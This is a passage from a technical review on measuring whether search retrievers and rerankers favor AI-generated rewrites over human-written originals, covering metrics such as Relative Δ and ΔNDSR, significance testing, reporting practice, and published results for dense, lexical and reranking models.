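Here $\text{rel}_i$ is 1 if the document at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is the number of relevant documents. In a source-bias test, both count only documents from the source being scored.

Suppose a retriever is given the query "how long is the ferry to Sorn" and ranks a page about another ferry first, the machine-written version of the right passage second, and the human-written version third. Each source has one relevant document, so the best possible total for each is 1. At k = 5, the machine score is 0.63 and the human score is 0.50. At k = 1, both scores are zero because the top result is irrelevant, so the query contributes nothing to the comparison.

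Some collections, such as NQ-UTD, have graded labels. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) replaces $\text{rel}_i$ with $2^{l_i}-1$, where $l_i$ is the label, so a document labeled 2 earns three times the credit of one labeled 1. Other software uses the label itself, so the document earns only twice the credit, and a tester should report which formula they used.

These per-source scores look low next to ordinary benchmark results because a human-written abstract has to outrank its own rewrite to reach rank 1. The dense retriever ANCE has an NDCG@1 of 38.7 on SciFact's human-written abstracts alone (papers multiply the score by 100). In the mixed corpus the human score falls to 15.3, although ANCE is no worse at finding relevant abstracts. Near-duplicates affect ordinary evaluations too. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) found that most systems' precision in the top ten changed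 depending on how near-duplicate passages were treated.

### Relative Δ

Relative Δ turns the two scores into a percentage gap. With $H$ for the human score and $G$ for the machine score, averaged over all queries,

$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{H-G}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H+G)}\times 100.$$

Relative Δ runs from −200, when only machine-written documents score above zero, to +200, when only human-written ones do. For ANCE on SciFact, $H$ is 15.3 and $G$ is 24.7. The difference, $H - G$, is −9.4 and the mean is 20.0, so Relative Δ is −9.4 / 20.0 × 100 = −47.0.

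That sounds like a landslide, so it helps to turn it back into queries. Out of SciFact's 300, ANCE put a relevant human-written abstract first for 46 queries, a relevant rewrite first for 74, and something irrelevant first for 180. Among the 120 queries with a relevant top result, the machine version won 62%. The same conversion works for any Relative Δ at rank 1 with yes/no labels:

$$\text{machine share}=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\text{Relative }\Delta}{400}$$

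Papers sometimes misprint the formula. Xion and Nejdl, for example, omit the factor of one half. Their printed formula would give ANCE a score of −23.5, but their results table lists −47.0, so they evidently used the original version. Omitting the half is harmless in itself, since it only changes the range to −100 to +100. But someone who implements the printed formula and compares the result with the published tables could wrongly conclude that a new retriever has half the bias of the old ones.

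A more serious problem is that the same gap produces a larger Relative Δ when both scores are low. Before relevance fine-tuning, the retriever E5 scores 5.3 for human text and 20.3 for machine text on SciFact, a gap of 15.0 points. On NQ320K it scores 33.2 and 19.7, a gap of 13.5 points in the other direction. Relative Δ is −117.2 on SciFact and +51.0 on NQ320K.

When scores are low, few queries also determine Relative Δ. Xion and Nejdl report −75.9 on SciFact for a version of AugTriever, a retriever that learns from synthetic queries, after they fine-tuned it on MS MARCO. The scores behind that figure are 3.0 and 6.7, or 9 queries against 20, so it is weaker evidence of a preference than ANCE's −47.0, which comes from 46 queries against 74. If each of these top results had been a coin flip, a split at least as uneven as AugTriever's would occur about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven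 as ANCE's about 1% of the time. Papers should therefore report $H$ and $G$ next to every Relative Δ, as Xion and Nejdl do.

### ΔNDSR@k

Huang, Chen and colleagues object to NDCG for this purpose because it mixes up a document's source with its relevance. Their alternative, the normalized discounted source ratio (NDSR), is the metric from the length experiment. It needs no relevance labels and uses the same rank weights as NDCG:

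$$\text{NDSR}_c\text{@}k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\text{source}(d_i)=c]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

$$\Delta\text{NDSR@}k=\text{NDSR}_{\text{human}}\text{@}k-\text{NDSR}_{\text{machine}}\text{@}k$$

For example, if the top five results are machine, human, machine, machine, human, the human-written documents at ranks 2 and 5 have 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02 of the total weight of 2.95, or 34.5%. The machine-written ones have 1 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 1.93, or 65.5%. ΔNDSR@5 is therefore about −0.31.

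The two metrics can indicate opposite preferences. In an example from Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper, human-written documents hold six of the top ten places, including the first two, but those two have no relevance labels. The relevant machine-written documents are at ranks 3 and 4, and the relevant human-written ones are at ranks 6 and 8. ΔNDSR@10 is about +0.31, while Relative Δ is about −32 if each source has the same number of relevant documents.

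Missing relevance labels are a much smaller problem in a matched-pair test than on the open web. If a human-written passage has no label, its rewrite has none either, so the omission affects both sources equally. NDSR has a different weakness, which is that it also counts irrelevant documents. If the relevant human-written passage ranks first and four irrelevant rewrites fill the rest of the top five, ΔNDSR is −0.32, even though the reader sees a human-written answer first. Irrelevant pairs are still fair evidence of source bias, because neither version answers the query. But a rewrite of one document can also outrank the human version of another because it is more relevant, and ΔNDSR does not separate these cases.

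ΔNDSR can in theory range from −1 to +1, but even a strong preference can produce a small value. A retriever that always places the machine version directly above the human one would have a top five of machine, human, machine, human, machine, and a ΔNDSR@5 of only −0.28. If the two versions are always adjacent and the machine version ranks higher in a share $p$ of the pairs, the expected value is $-0.28\times(2p-1)$. The average of about −0.105 for fine-tuned retrievers on *Cocktail*'s original rewrites would then correspond to the machine version ranking higher in about 69% of pairs. This conversion is rough because the two versions are not always adjacent.

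### Why rank 1 exaggerates

*Cocktail* uses rank 1 for its headline results because users are most likely to view and click the top result. That is reasonable for web search, but it also makes the preference look as large as possible, because the two versions of a document usually have similar scores and only one can be first. A score gap of 0.001 can give the version at rank 1 full credit and the other none. At k = 5, the other version still gets 0.63 if it lands at rank 2.

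Suppose the relevant pair always occupies ranks 1 and 2, and the machine version wins 60% of the time. Relative Δ is then −40 at rank 1 and −9 at rank 5, from exactly the same lists. The published figures for ANCE on SciFact show the same pattern. The first column of numbers uses the rewrites from the 2024 paper by Dai and colleagues, and the second uses the new rewrites that they generated for *Cocktail*:

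| Metric for ANCE on SciFact | 2024 rewrites | *Cocktail* rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Δ at rank 1 | −47.0 | −29.6 |
| Relative Δ at rank 3 | −17.3 | −5.9 |
| Relative Δ at rank 5 | −14.2 | −4.0 |
| ΔNDSR@5 | not reported | −0.025 (not significant) |

The same retriever's scores of −29.6 and −0.025 convert to similar machine win rates, about 57% and 54%, even though the scores themselves look very different.

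In retrieval-augmented generation, the answering model reads several documents, so the order of the top two may hardly matter. The natural choice of k is the number of documents the system passes to that model. If it passes five, a tester should report the result for the top five first and the result for rank 1 as a supplement.

### The paired win rate and the score margin

A more direct measure is the paired win rate, the share of relevant pairs in which the machine version scores higher than the human one. A tie counts as half a win, so a ranker with no preference has a win rate of 50%. If a query has several relevant pairs, the tester averages within the query first so that a query with many pairs doesn't dominate the result.

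The win rate uses queries that add nothing to NDCG@1 because their top result is irrelevant. ANCE had 180 such queries out of 300 on SciFact, but each still has a relevant document with a human-written and an AI-generated version, and ANCE scored one version higher than the other. The win rate is also easier to interpret than a score such as −47.0.

The score margin is the machine version's score minus the human version's. It measures how decisively the machine version won, which the win rate does not show.

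Two hypothetical retrievers, A and B, both score the machine version 0.812 on the ferry query. A scores the human version 0.809, and B scores it 0.740. Both score the best other document, which is about a different subject, 0.745. Both retrievers therefore rank the machine version first and have a Relative Δ of −200 at rank 1 for this query. But A ranks the human version second, while B ranks it third, below the document on a different subject.

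Raw margins are not comparable between retrievers, since one model's scores may run from 0.7 to 0.9 and another's from 60 to 90. Dividing each margin by the standard deviation of the query's top 100 scores mostly fixes this. The median over all queries summarizes the margins better than the mean, which a few extreme pairs can distort.

The margin also helps show whether the bias could do harm outside the test. If machine-written text wins 70% of comparisons by tiny margins, the retriever is mostly reordering documents that say the same thing. At the same win rate, large margins could put machine-written text above human-written text that answers the query better.

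### How sure the result is

The tester wants to generalize to other queries, so the uncertainty calculation should treat queries as the sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between two models' scores on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. This usually gives a smaller standard error than treating the scores as independent, because two models tend to do badly on the same questions. At rank 1 in a source-bias test, it gives a larger one, because only one version can be first and the two scores are therefore negatively correlated. For ANCE on SciFact, the standard error of the gap between human and machine scores is 3.2 points if they are treated as independent and 3.6 if they are paired. With the paired error, the gap of −9.4 points has a 95% interval of about −16 to −2, or roughly −81 to −12 in Relative Δ.

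The paired t-test and the permutation test are both sound ways to compute a p-value. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) compared five tests on simulated retrieval scores, using more than 500 million p-values, and found that these two kept their false-positive rates at the expected level. The Wilcoxon test and a common form of the bootstrap test produced too many false positives. A permutation test is easy to adapt to source bias. The program randomly swaps the "human" and "machine" labels within each query, recomputes the average gap, and repeats this about 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the observed one.

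The bootstrap can still give an interval for Relative Δ, which is a ratio of averages and has no simple standard error. The tester draws 300 queries at random from the original 300, with repeats allowed, recomputes $H$, $G$ and Relative Δ, and does this thousands of times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the Relative Δ values.

Resampling has to use whole queries. DL19 has 43 queries with about 95 relevant documents each, which makes roughly 4,100 pairs but far fewer independent observations. Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. If a tester generates several rewrites of each document, those also have to be resampled together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question with all its paraphrases for the same reason.

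**Sample size.** With one pair per query, the number of queries needed to detect a win rate $p$ with 80% power at the 5% level is about

$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}.$$

Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 780 pairs, and detecting 52% takes about 4,900. Only seven of the 16 *Cocktail* datasets have at least 780 queries. SciFact has 300, which gives a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points and is enough to detect a true win rate of about 58% or higher. DL19 has 43, so the true rate would have to be about 71% or higher to be detected. A non-significant result on a dataset that small is weak evidence that a retriever is unbiased.

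**Many datasets.** Huang et al. (2026) test 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and mark which of the 182 results have p < 0.05. If no retriever had any preference, about nine results would still be marked. Holm's method corrects for this. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/182, the next smallest with 0.05/181 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to every comparison the user ran, so users can't correct only for the ones they chose to publish.

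*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) suggests also reporting how many datasets show the effect, and using a stricter count when the datasets are not independent. The stricter count is right here because MS MARCO, DL19 and DL20 share the same passages.

None of these intervals accounts for variation between sets of rewrites. When Dai and colleagues regenerated the SciFact rewrites for *Cocktail* with a new prompt, ANCE's preference score at rank 1 went from −47.0 to −29.6, and Contriever's went from −25.5 to +1.5. They call the discrepancies slight. Both changes are small enough to be noise given the number of queries, but the two sets suggest different conclusions about Contriever. Scoring two sets of rewrites from the same model and prompt against each other shows how large a "preference" can arise when the authorship is identical.

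### What to report

Someone who wants to check or reuse a source-bias result needs the following:

- The human collection and its date, the generator and its version, the exact prompt, and the number of pairs dropped, with reasons.
- The retriever's exact checkpoint, length limit and numerical precision, and whether the search was exact or approximate.
- The number of queries and of relevant pairs per query.
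- Retrieval accuracy on the human-written corpus alone, since a preference in a retriever that rarely finds the right document is of little practical interest.
- The human and machine NDCG scores at each k, with Relative Δ and the formula used for it.
- ΔNDSR@k, with k matched to what the user or the answering model sees.
- The paired win rate, the number of ties and how the software broke them, and the median score margin with its unit.
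- A 95% interval for each main result, the significance test, and the total number of comparisons, including any that the paper leaves out.
- The results of the check with identical copies and of a second set of rewrites.
- A file with both scores and both ranks for every pair, so that others can compute whichever metric they prefer.

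## What the tests show for first-stage retrievers

Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison so far, testing 13 dense retrievers on 14 of the *Cocktail* datasets with Llama 2's rewrites as the machine-written half. They scored each run by ΔNDSR@5, the human share of the top five minus the machine share. Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels, and three were trained without any. The other five are general-purpose embedding models, trained on a mixture of tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

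The table shows the published figures averaged over the 14 datasets. The number in brackets is how many results in that direction are significant at the 5% level. The last column is ordinary ranking accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

| Retriever | Training | Mean ΔNDSR@5 | Datasets leaning to machine text | Datasets leaning to human text | Mean NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | relevance labels | −0.106 | 14 (10) | 0 | 0.50 |
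| TAS-B | relevance labels | −0.115 | 14 (13) | 0 | 0.55 |
| coCondenser | relevance labels | −0.104 | 14 (12) | 0 | 0.54 |
| RetroMAE | relevance labels | −0.099 | 14 (12) | 0 | 0.58 |
| DRAGON | relevance labels | −0.099 | 14 (14) | 0 | 0.59 |
| BGE | general-purpose | −0.013 | 7 (5) | 7 (2) | 0.60 |
| BCE | general-purpose | +0.204 | 2 (1) | 12 (9) | 0.47 |
| GTE | general-purpose | −0.072 | 13 (10) | 1 (1) | 0.60 |
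| E5 | general-purpose | +0.007 | 4 (3) | 10 (4) | 0.59 |
| M3E | general-purpose | +0.061 | 3 (2) | 11 (9) | 0.41 |
| Contriever | no labels | +0.019 | 7 (6) | 7 (6) | 0.45 |
| E5 before fine-tuning | no labels | −0.020 | 8 (7) | 6 (4) | 0.53 |
| SimCSE | no labels | +0.167 | 1 (1) | 13 (12) | 0.26 |

All 70 results in the first group lean toward machine text, but nine are not significant: ANCE on DL19, DL20, Touché-2020 and SciFact; TAS-B on DL20; coCondenser on DL19 and DL20; and RetroMAE on DL20 and Touché-2020. SciFact has 300 queries and the other three datasets have about 50 each, so a modest preference could easily fail to reach significance on them. The 70 results are far from independent, because the retrievers have similar training and three of the datasets share their passages. But even for a single retriever, results on 12 separate collections would all lean the same way by chance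 only about once in 2,000 tries.

The size of the preference varies much more between datasets than between these five retrievers. The smallest preference is RetroMAE's −0.010 on FEVER, which is statistically significant only because FEVER has 6,666 queries. The largest is coCondenser's −0.340 on TREC-COVID. A retriever that always put each rewrite directly above its original would score only about −0.28, so coCondenser must also be ranking rewrites of some documents above the human versions of others. This can happen often on TREC-COVID because it has about 430 relevant documents per query.

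Length probably explains part of the variation between datasets. The five retrievers' average preference is strongest on TREC-COVID (−0.23), Touché-2020 (−0.20) and FiQA-2018 (−0.19), where Llama 2 shortened the texts by 16% to 19%. It is weakest on HotpotQA (−0.02), where the rewrites are less than 2% shorter. Across the 12 distinct collections, the correlation between shortening and preference is about 0.6. SciFact is an exception, as its rewrites are 15% shorter but the preference is only −0.04.

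The retrievers in the other two groups do not all favor the same source. BCE, a bilingual model from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao, favors human text on 12 datasets. Its score on Climate-FEVER is +0.642, which means human-written documents hold about 82% of the rank-weighted top five. GTE favors machine text on 13 datasets. E5 looks neutral on average only because its scores of −0.185 on Touché-2020 and +0.215 on Climate-FEVER partly cancel out. Contriever without fine-tuning shows the same pattern with larger scores, +0.280 on MS MARCO and −0.273 on HotpotQA. A retriever with an average near zero can therefore still favor one source on a particular collection.

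SimCSE has one of the strongest preferences for human text but is by far the worst ranker of the 13. ΔNDSR also counts irrelevant documents, and SimCSE ranks so poorly that they fill much of its top five. Its score therefore mostly reflects which irrelevant texts it ranks high.

Huang and colleagues attribute the first group's preference to relevance labels. If so, retrievers with little or no training on these labels should score near zero, and several do on average. But this doesn't explain why BCE and SimCSE favor human text, and by more on average than any of the first five favor machine text.

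### How the new results narrow the original claim

The first tests gave a simpler picture. Dai and colleagues tried four dense retrievers and two lexical ones on SciFact and NQ320K, and reported these Relative Δ values at rank 1 (negative means that machine text ranks higher):

| Retriever | SciFact, Llama 2 rewrites | SciFact, ChatGPT rewrites | NQ320K, Llama 2 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −47.0 | −31.4 | −26.9 |
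| BERM | −37.0 | −32.8 | −51.8 |
| TAS-B | −45.3 | −22.1 | −7.1 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | −25.5 | −31.6 | −22.6 |
| BM25 | +23.9 | 0.0 | +16.5 |
| TF-IDF | +25.6 | +30.5 | +70.5 |

All four dense retrievers favor machine text in every column, and by smaller margins at ranks 3 and 5. Even the weakest result, TAS-B's −7.1 on NQ320K, is unlikely to be chance. The human version ranked first for about 2,010 queries and the machine version for about 2,160. A retriever with no preference would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time.

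On SciFact, the ChatGPT rewrites average 204 words and the human abstracts 202, so the dense retrievers favored machine text that was, on average, no shorter than the original. This agrees with the later experiment in which Huang and colleagues lengthened the rewrites.

*Cocktail* then extended the test to eight dense retrievers and 16 datasets. At rank 1, 115 of the 128 retriever-dataset combinations favored machine text, with an average Relative Δ of −29. Dai and colleagues concluded that the bias is widespread in neural retrieval models, regardless of domain or task.

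*Cocktail* used BERT to filter and merge rewrites in six of its datasets, but this doesn't seem to have exaggerated these figures. The average Relative Δ for the eight dense retrievers is −25 on those six datasets and −32 on the other ten. This is only a rough check because the datasets also differ in other ways.

The conclusion about neural retrievers in general went beyond the evidence, because every dense retriever in both studies had been fine-tuned on MS MARCO, which Xion and Nejdl identify as a possible confounder. The 2026 comparison added eight retrievers trained in other ways, and more than half of their results favor human text. The original finding holds up well for dense retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels. For the others, the direction of the preference depends on the model and the collection.

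Someone running a general-purpose embedding model in production can't infer its source bias from the results for ANCE or TAS-B. The early studies still tested an important group, because retrievers like these were the standard choice for passage search at the time and many systems may still run them.

### Are better retrievers more biased?

*Cocktail* also reports that more accurate neural models favor machine text more strongly, with a correlation of −0.772 between accuracy at rank 1 and Relative Δ. Dai and colleagues call this a trade-off and suggest that strong models get part of their accuracy from shortcuts. If so, an operator would have to choose between good results and even treatment of the two sources.

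The correlation was calculated across 12 models, which include the eight dense retrievers, two smaller versions of BERT and two rerankers. For the eight dense retrievers alone, the correlation is about −0.65, based on the published averages. This figure depends heavily on DL19, which has only 43 queries. DRAGON, the most accurate of the eight, has a Relative Δ of −111 on DL19, and this counts as much in its average as its result on HotpotQA, which has 7,405 queries. Without DL19, the correlation for the eight weakens to about −0.2, and ANCE, one of the less accurate retrievers, becomes the most biased.

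Two smaller experiments in *Cocktail* are better evidence for a link between accuracy and bias, because they keep the training data the same. One compared BERT retrievers of four sizes, from 11 million to 340 million parameters, and found that both accuracy and the preference for machine text rose with size. The other changed only the pooling, the step that combines the vectors for individual tokens into one embedding. Weighted averaging, which gives tokens different weights by position, produced the best rankings and the strongest bias, while taking the maximum of each dimension produced the worst rankings and less bias.

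All the *Cocktail* retrievers were trained on MS MARCO, so the presence or absence of that training can't explain the correlation between accuracy and bias. The shared training could still produce it if the MS MARCO labels teach style along with relevance. A larger or better-designed model would then learn both more thoroughly, and so become more accurate and more biased. In that case, a model trained differently could become equally accurate without learning the same preference.

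The 2026 results allow a test of this, and they mostly support it:

- BGE, GTE and E5 are about as accurate as DRAGON (0.59 to 0.60), but their mean preferences are −0.013, −0.072 and +0.007, against DRAGON's −0.099.
- E5 before fine-tuning is nearly as accurate as coCondenser (0.53 against 0.54) but has about a fifth of its preference for machine text.
- Among the five retrievers trained on relevance labels, the link disappears. DRAGON is the most accurate and ties with RetroMAE for the smallest mean preference.

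Across all 13 retrievers, accuracy and ΔNDSR@5 have a correlation of about −0.7, largely because three retrievers with low accuracy, SimCSE, M3E and BCE, lean toward human text. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the most accurate retrievers are the most biased toward machine text.

One weakness of the test is that its groups are not cleanly separated. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that some general-purpose models may have seen retrieval data, and Xion and Nejdl list MS MARCO among the datasets used to fine-tune E5. So some training on MS MARCO is evidently compatible with an average near zero, at least when MS MARCO is part of a mixture.

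The bias also occurs without training on MS MARCO. Huang and colleagues tested a version of DPR, an early dense retriever, trained only on Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. It favors machine text significantly on all 14 datasets. Its mean ΔNDSR@5 is −0.263, more than twice the size of any retriever's in the table, and its score on FiQA-2018 is −0.631. The common factor therefore seems to be heavy reliance on relevance labels, whichever collection they come from.

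There is some evidence that improving a retriever within one training recipe also increases its source bias, and fairly good evidence that a retriever can be highly accurate without being strongly biased. An operator who finds a biased retriever therefore has reason to try an equally accurate model with different training before accepting a trade-off between accuracy and bias.

### Lexical retrievers

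BM25 and TF-IDF favored human text in most of the first tests, but the evidence that BM25 did so was weak. On SciFact with Llama 2's rewrites, BM25 put the human version first for 80 queries and the machine version first for 63, a difference well within chance. With ChatGPT's rewrites, it showed no preference at rank 1 and slightly favored machine text at rank 3. The results on NQ320K are firmer because it has far more queries, although BM25 found a relevant passage at rank 1 for only about 13% of them.

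In *Cocktail*, BM25 favors human text on 11 of 16 datasets, with a mean Relative Δ of +22. The exceptions are NFCorpus, NQ, FiQA-2018, Touché-2020 and FEVER. The mean is positive because of the six datasets with merged rewrites, where BM25 averages +65. On the other ten, which have a single rewrite per document, it averages −4, close to neutral. Merging may have moved the wording further from the original, and thus from the words people used in their queries.

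In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang and colleagues argue that lexical retrievers favor documents that use words in proportions closest to those in the queries, and have no fixed preference for human or AI text. When people write the queries, the closest matches are usually human-written.

The argument starts from query likelihood, a lexical method that treats a document as a bag of words and asks how probable the query's words are in it:

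$$s(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\log P(w\mid d)$$

Now draw a query and a document at random and average the score. Each word $w$ counts in proportion to $P_Q(w)$, how often it occurs in queries. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so $P_D(w)$, the word's average probability in the documents, gives an upper limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(q,d)]\;\le\;\sum_w P_Q(w)\log P_D(w)\;=\;-\mathrm{KL}(P_Q\,\|\,P_D)+\sum_w P_Q(w)\log P_Q(w)$$

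The last sum depends only on the queries. The KL divergence, $\sum_w P_Q(w)\log\frac{P_Q(w)}{P_D(w)}$, measures how far the documents' word use is from the queries'. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the limit is higher for the half of the corpus whose word use is closer to the queries'.

A two-word toy example shows how the direction can flip. The study found that language models often replace "important" with "significant". Suppose people's queries use these words in a ratio of 80 to 20, human documents 70 to 30, and rewrites 40 to 60. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the queries is 0.03 for the human documents and 0.33 for the rewrites, so the human documents match the queries better. If a language model rephrases the queries so that their ratio becomes 30 to 70, while the documents stay the same, the divergences become 0.34 and 0.02, and the rewrites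 match better.

The proof does not fully establish the claim. It compares upper limits on the average scores, and the half with the higher limit could still have the lower average if its documents differ more from one another. It also pairs queries and documents at random, whereas users care about the few relevant documents at the top. Most of the support for the claim therefore comes from the experiments.

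Huang and colleagues tested four lexical methods (TF-IDF, BM25, query likelihood and divergence from randomness) on eight collections, using human documents and Llama 3 rewrites of them. They measured source preference in the top 200 results on a scale from −1 for machine text to +1 for human text. With human queries, all 32 combinations of method and collection lean toward human text, 31 of them significantly. When GPT-4 rephrases the queries, all 32 scores shift toward machine text, and half of them now favor it. BM25's average drops from +0.18 to +0.03.

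These results are a little more mixed than the paper's summary, in which lexical retrievers tend to prefer machine-written documents when a language model writes the queries. On MS MARCO, BM25 still clearly favors human text (+0.19, down from +0.35). But the consistent shift is good evidence that the queries matter. GPT-4 and Llama 3 come from different companies, so the effect doesn't depend on one model writing both the queries and the documents.

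The difference in KL divergence between the two halves correlates with the measured preference at 0.93 to 0.96 for the four methods. Each correlation uses the same eight collections twice, once per query type, so the data points are not all independent. Some correlation is also close to guaranteed, because these methods score documents by the same word counts that go into the divergence.

The study also found that in eight of nine collections, the language models used the 2,000 most common words more evenly than human writers did. In all nine, the models' use of rarer words fell off more steeply with rank, which suggests a narrower range of them. One of the nine consists of answers that ChatGPT wrote directly to users' questions, so at least these differences in vocabulary are not a side effect of rewriting. The models also used more synonyms within a document. This can raise a lexical score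 by making the document more likely to contain the user's word, or lower it by reducing how often any one word is repeated. So one can't predict from the documents alone which version BM25 will favor.

The two studies get opposite results for BM25 on the human-written collections NQ, FiQA-2018 and FEVER. It leans toward machine text in *Cocktail* and toward human text in the other study. The studies use different generators (Llama 2 in *Cocktail*, Llama 3 in the other) and different metrics, since *Cocktail* counts only relevant documents at rank 1. Either difference could explain the opposite results. A tester who wants to use BM25 as a neutral or human-leaning baseline should therefore measure its preference on the same pairs first.

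### Newer embedding models and newer text

According to Xion and Nejdl, researchers have also reported that image and video retrieval models favor AI-generated content. For text, the largest gaps in the evidence concern current systems.

All 13 retrievers in the 2026 comparison are base-size encoders, which are small by current standards. Many newer embedding models are adapted from large language models with billions of parameters, and no published study appears to have run the standard matched-pair test on a model of this type. The closest is *Writing Style Matters*, which included SFR-Embedding-2_R, an embedding model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. But that study ranked each original against nine rewrites at once, so it gives an average order of styles and no win rate for human against machine text.

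The machine-written documents in these tests are also out of date. The newest generator in a standard test is Qwen3-32B, which Huang and colleagues tried on five of the datasets. The five retrievers trained on relevance labels favored its text less strongly than Llama 2's rewrites of the same documents, with mean preferences of −0.08 to −0.11 for Qwen3-32B and −0.09 to −0.15 for Llama 2. Two generators are too few to conclude that retrievers favor newer models' text less.

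No published matched-pair test appears to use text from the leading models of 2026, so even the direction of the bias is unknown for a current embedding model searching an index full of recently generated pages.

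## Testing rerankers

A reranker needs its own test because it reorders only the candidates it receives. If BM25 ranks the human-written ferry passage 97th and its AI rewrite 104th, a reranker that gets the top 100 never compares the two, yet the usual scoring can record a win for the human version. A fair test therefore gives every reranker the same frozen pool, a saved list of candidates for each query that contains both members of every pair.

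In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, Arat and Sefer (2026) gave three language models and BM25 the same 345 groups of eight news articles, each group on one subject, so any difference in the output had to come from the rankers. They did not compare human and machine text, but the same method could be used to test for source bias. In a second experiment, on 123 standard search queries, 69% of a small cross-encoder's top three passages were relevant, as were 74% of GPT-5.4-mini's, but the two typically agreed on only about one of the three. Finding a source bias in one accurate reranker is therefore weak evidence that another has it.

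For matched pairs, the tester can run the first-stage retriever on the mixed corpus, keep the top 50 results, and add the other version of any document that appears without it. The tester also adds the relevant pair if the retriever missed it. Searching only the human-written corpus and then adding the rewrites would be simpler, but it would select documents whose human versions match the query well, and the rewrites would match slightly less well on average.

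Testing on the frozen pool isolates the reranker's effect from the retriever's. To find out what users see, the tester also has to run the reranker on the retriever's real output, where some pairs will be missing one document.

### Procedures for the three designs

A pointwise reranker scores one document at a time, so the tester only has to score both versions and compare. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes how three common families compute their scores. monoT5 takes the query and document and outputs "true" or "false", and its score is the probability of "true". Rank1 does the same after writing out some reasoning. RankLLaMA outputs a number with no upper or lower limit.

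Probabilities can hide a preference because they bunch up near 1. If monoT5's log-odds for "true" are 9 for the human version and 11 for the AI rewrite, the probabilities are 0.99988 and 0.99998, and a 16-bit format may round both to 1. Saving the log-odds avoids this. Ratings from 1 to 5 by a language model can hide a preference too, because most pairs will tie.

With a pairwise reranker, which compares two documents at a time, the tester has to run every pair in both orders, because many models favor whichever passage comes first. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which had language models choose between human-written and machine-written descriptions, reports that GPT-4 picked the first option about 75% of the time on product descriptions and that a Mistral model did so 83% of the time.

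Running both orders keeps this habit from favoring either source, but the habit still pulls the overall result toward 50%. The same paper gives an example in which a model picks the first option 80% of the time and otherwise picks the machine text nine times in ten. With 200 pairs, the model could pick the first passage in both orders for 160 pairs, the machine version both times for 36, and the human version both times for 4. The machine share would be 58% overall but 90% among the consistent choices. A tester should report both figures, along with the number of pairs where the model's choice of text changed with the order. The 90% describes only 40 pairs, and the model showed no consistent preference for either source in the other 160.

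A listwise reranker is a language model that gets numbered passages in one prompt and returns an order such as "[4] > [2] > [1]". Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, tested such models as product recommenders and found that the input order can change their scores, their preferences between two items and the final ranking. Measures of consistency did not always track accuracy, so a model with a good benchmark score may still be sensitive to input order. *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most listwise rerankers are also sensitive to which identifier, such as a number, each passage gets.

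The standard remedy, from *Found in the Middle* (2023), is to shuffle the list several times, rank each shuffled list, and combine the rankings into one. A source-bias test can also run each shuffle twice, swapping the positions and numbers of the two documents in every pair for the second run, so that the human and AI versions occupy the same positions equally often. Arat and Sefer shuffled each pool once and gave all their models the same order. Over hundreds of pools, using one random order per pool doesn't favor either source, but it leaves more noise than swapping the pairs would.

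Ten pairs make a list of 20 documents, which fits in one prompt. For longer lists, many systems use a sliding window, in which the model orders a short stretch of the list at a time. *Found in the Middle* applies its shuffling inside each window.

Listwise rerankers also need a substitution test, because the presence of a near-duplicate may change the ranking. The tester gives the model a list of human-written passages, replaces one with its rewrite in the same position, and records how far the passage moves in the ranking. Arat and Sefer's results suggest that similarity between passages can affect which ones a model selects. Compared with BM25, GPT-5-mini chose top articles that were more alike, while Llama 3.1 8B chose less similar ones when selecting five. A model that avoids repetition could rank one version of a pair first and the other far down, which would look like a strong source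 preference even if the model chose between them almost at random.

### The first results

In their original study, Dai and colleagues tested two pointwise rerankers, monoT5 and a cross-encoder built on the small language model MiniLM. Both reordered BM25's top 100 results on SciFact. The table gives Relative Δ, where negative values mean the reranker favored machine text.

| Ranker | Llama 2 rewrites, rank 1 | Rank 3 | Rank 5 | ChatGPT rewrites, rank 1 | Rank 3 | Rank 5 |
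|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | +23.9 | +3.8 | +6.8 | 0.0 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| BM25, then MiniLM | −42.2 | −11.0 | −6.8 | −64.4 | −19.0 | −15.0 |
| BM25, then monoT5 | −67.3 | −14.2 | −11.0 | −59.4 | −15.5 | −13.7 |

Among the Llama 2 pairs, BM25 had put more human versions first, but both rerankers put more rewrites first. With monoT5, a relevant rewrite came first for 119 queries and a relevant original for 59. With MiniLM, the counts were 98 and 64. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

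Dai and colleagues also suggest that the bias is more severe in rerankers than in first-stage retrievers, but the evidence is thin. When the top result was relevant, it was the machine-written version in 67% of 178 queries for the reranker monoT5 and 62% of 120 queries for the dense retriever ANCE. With so few queries, the five-point gap could easily be noise.

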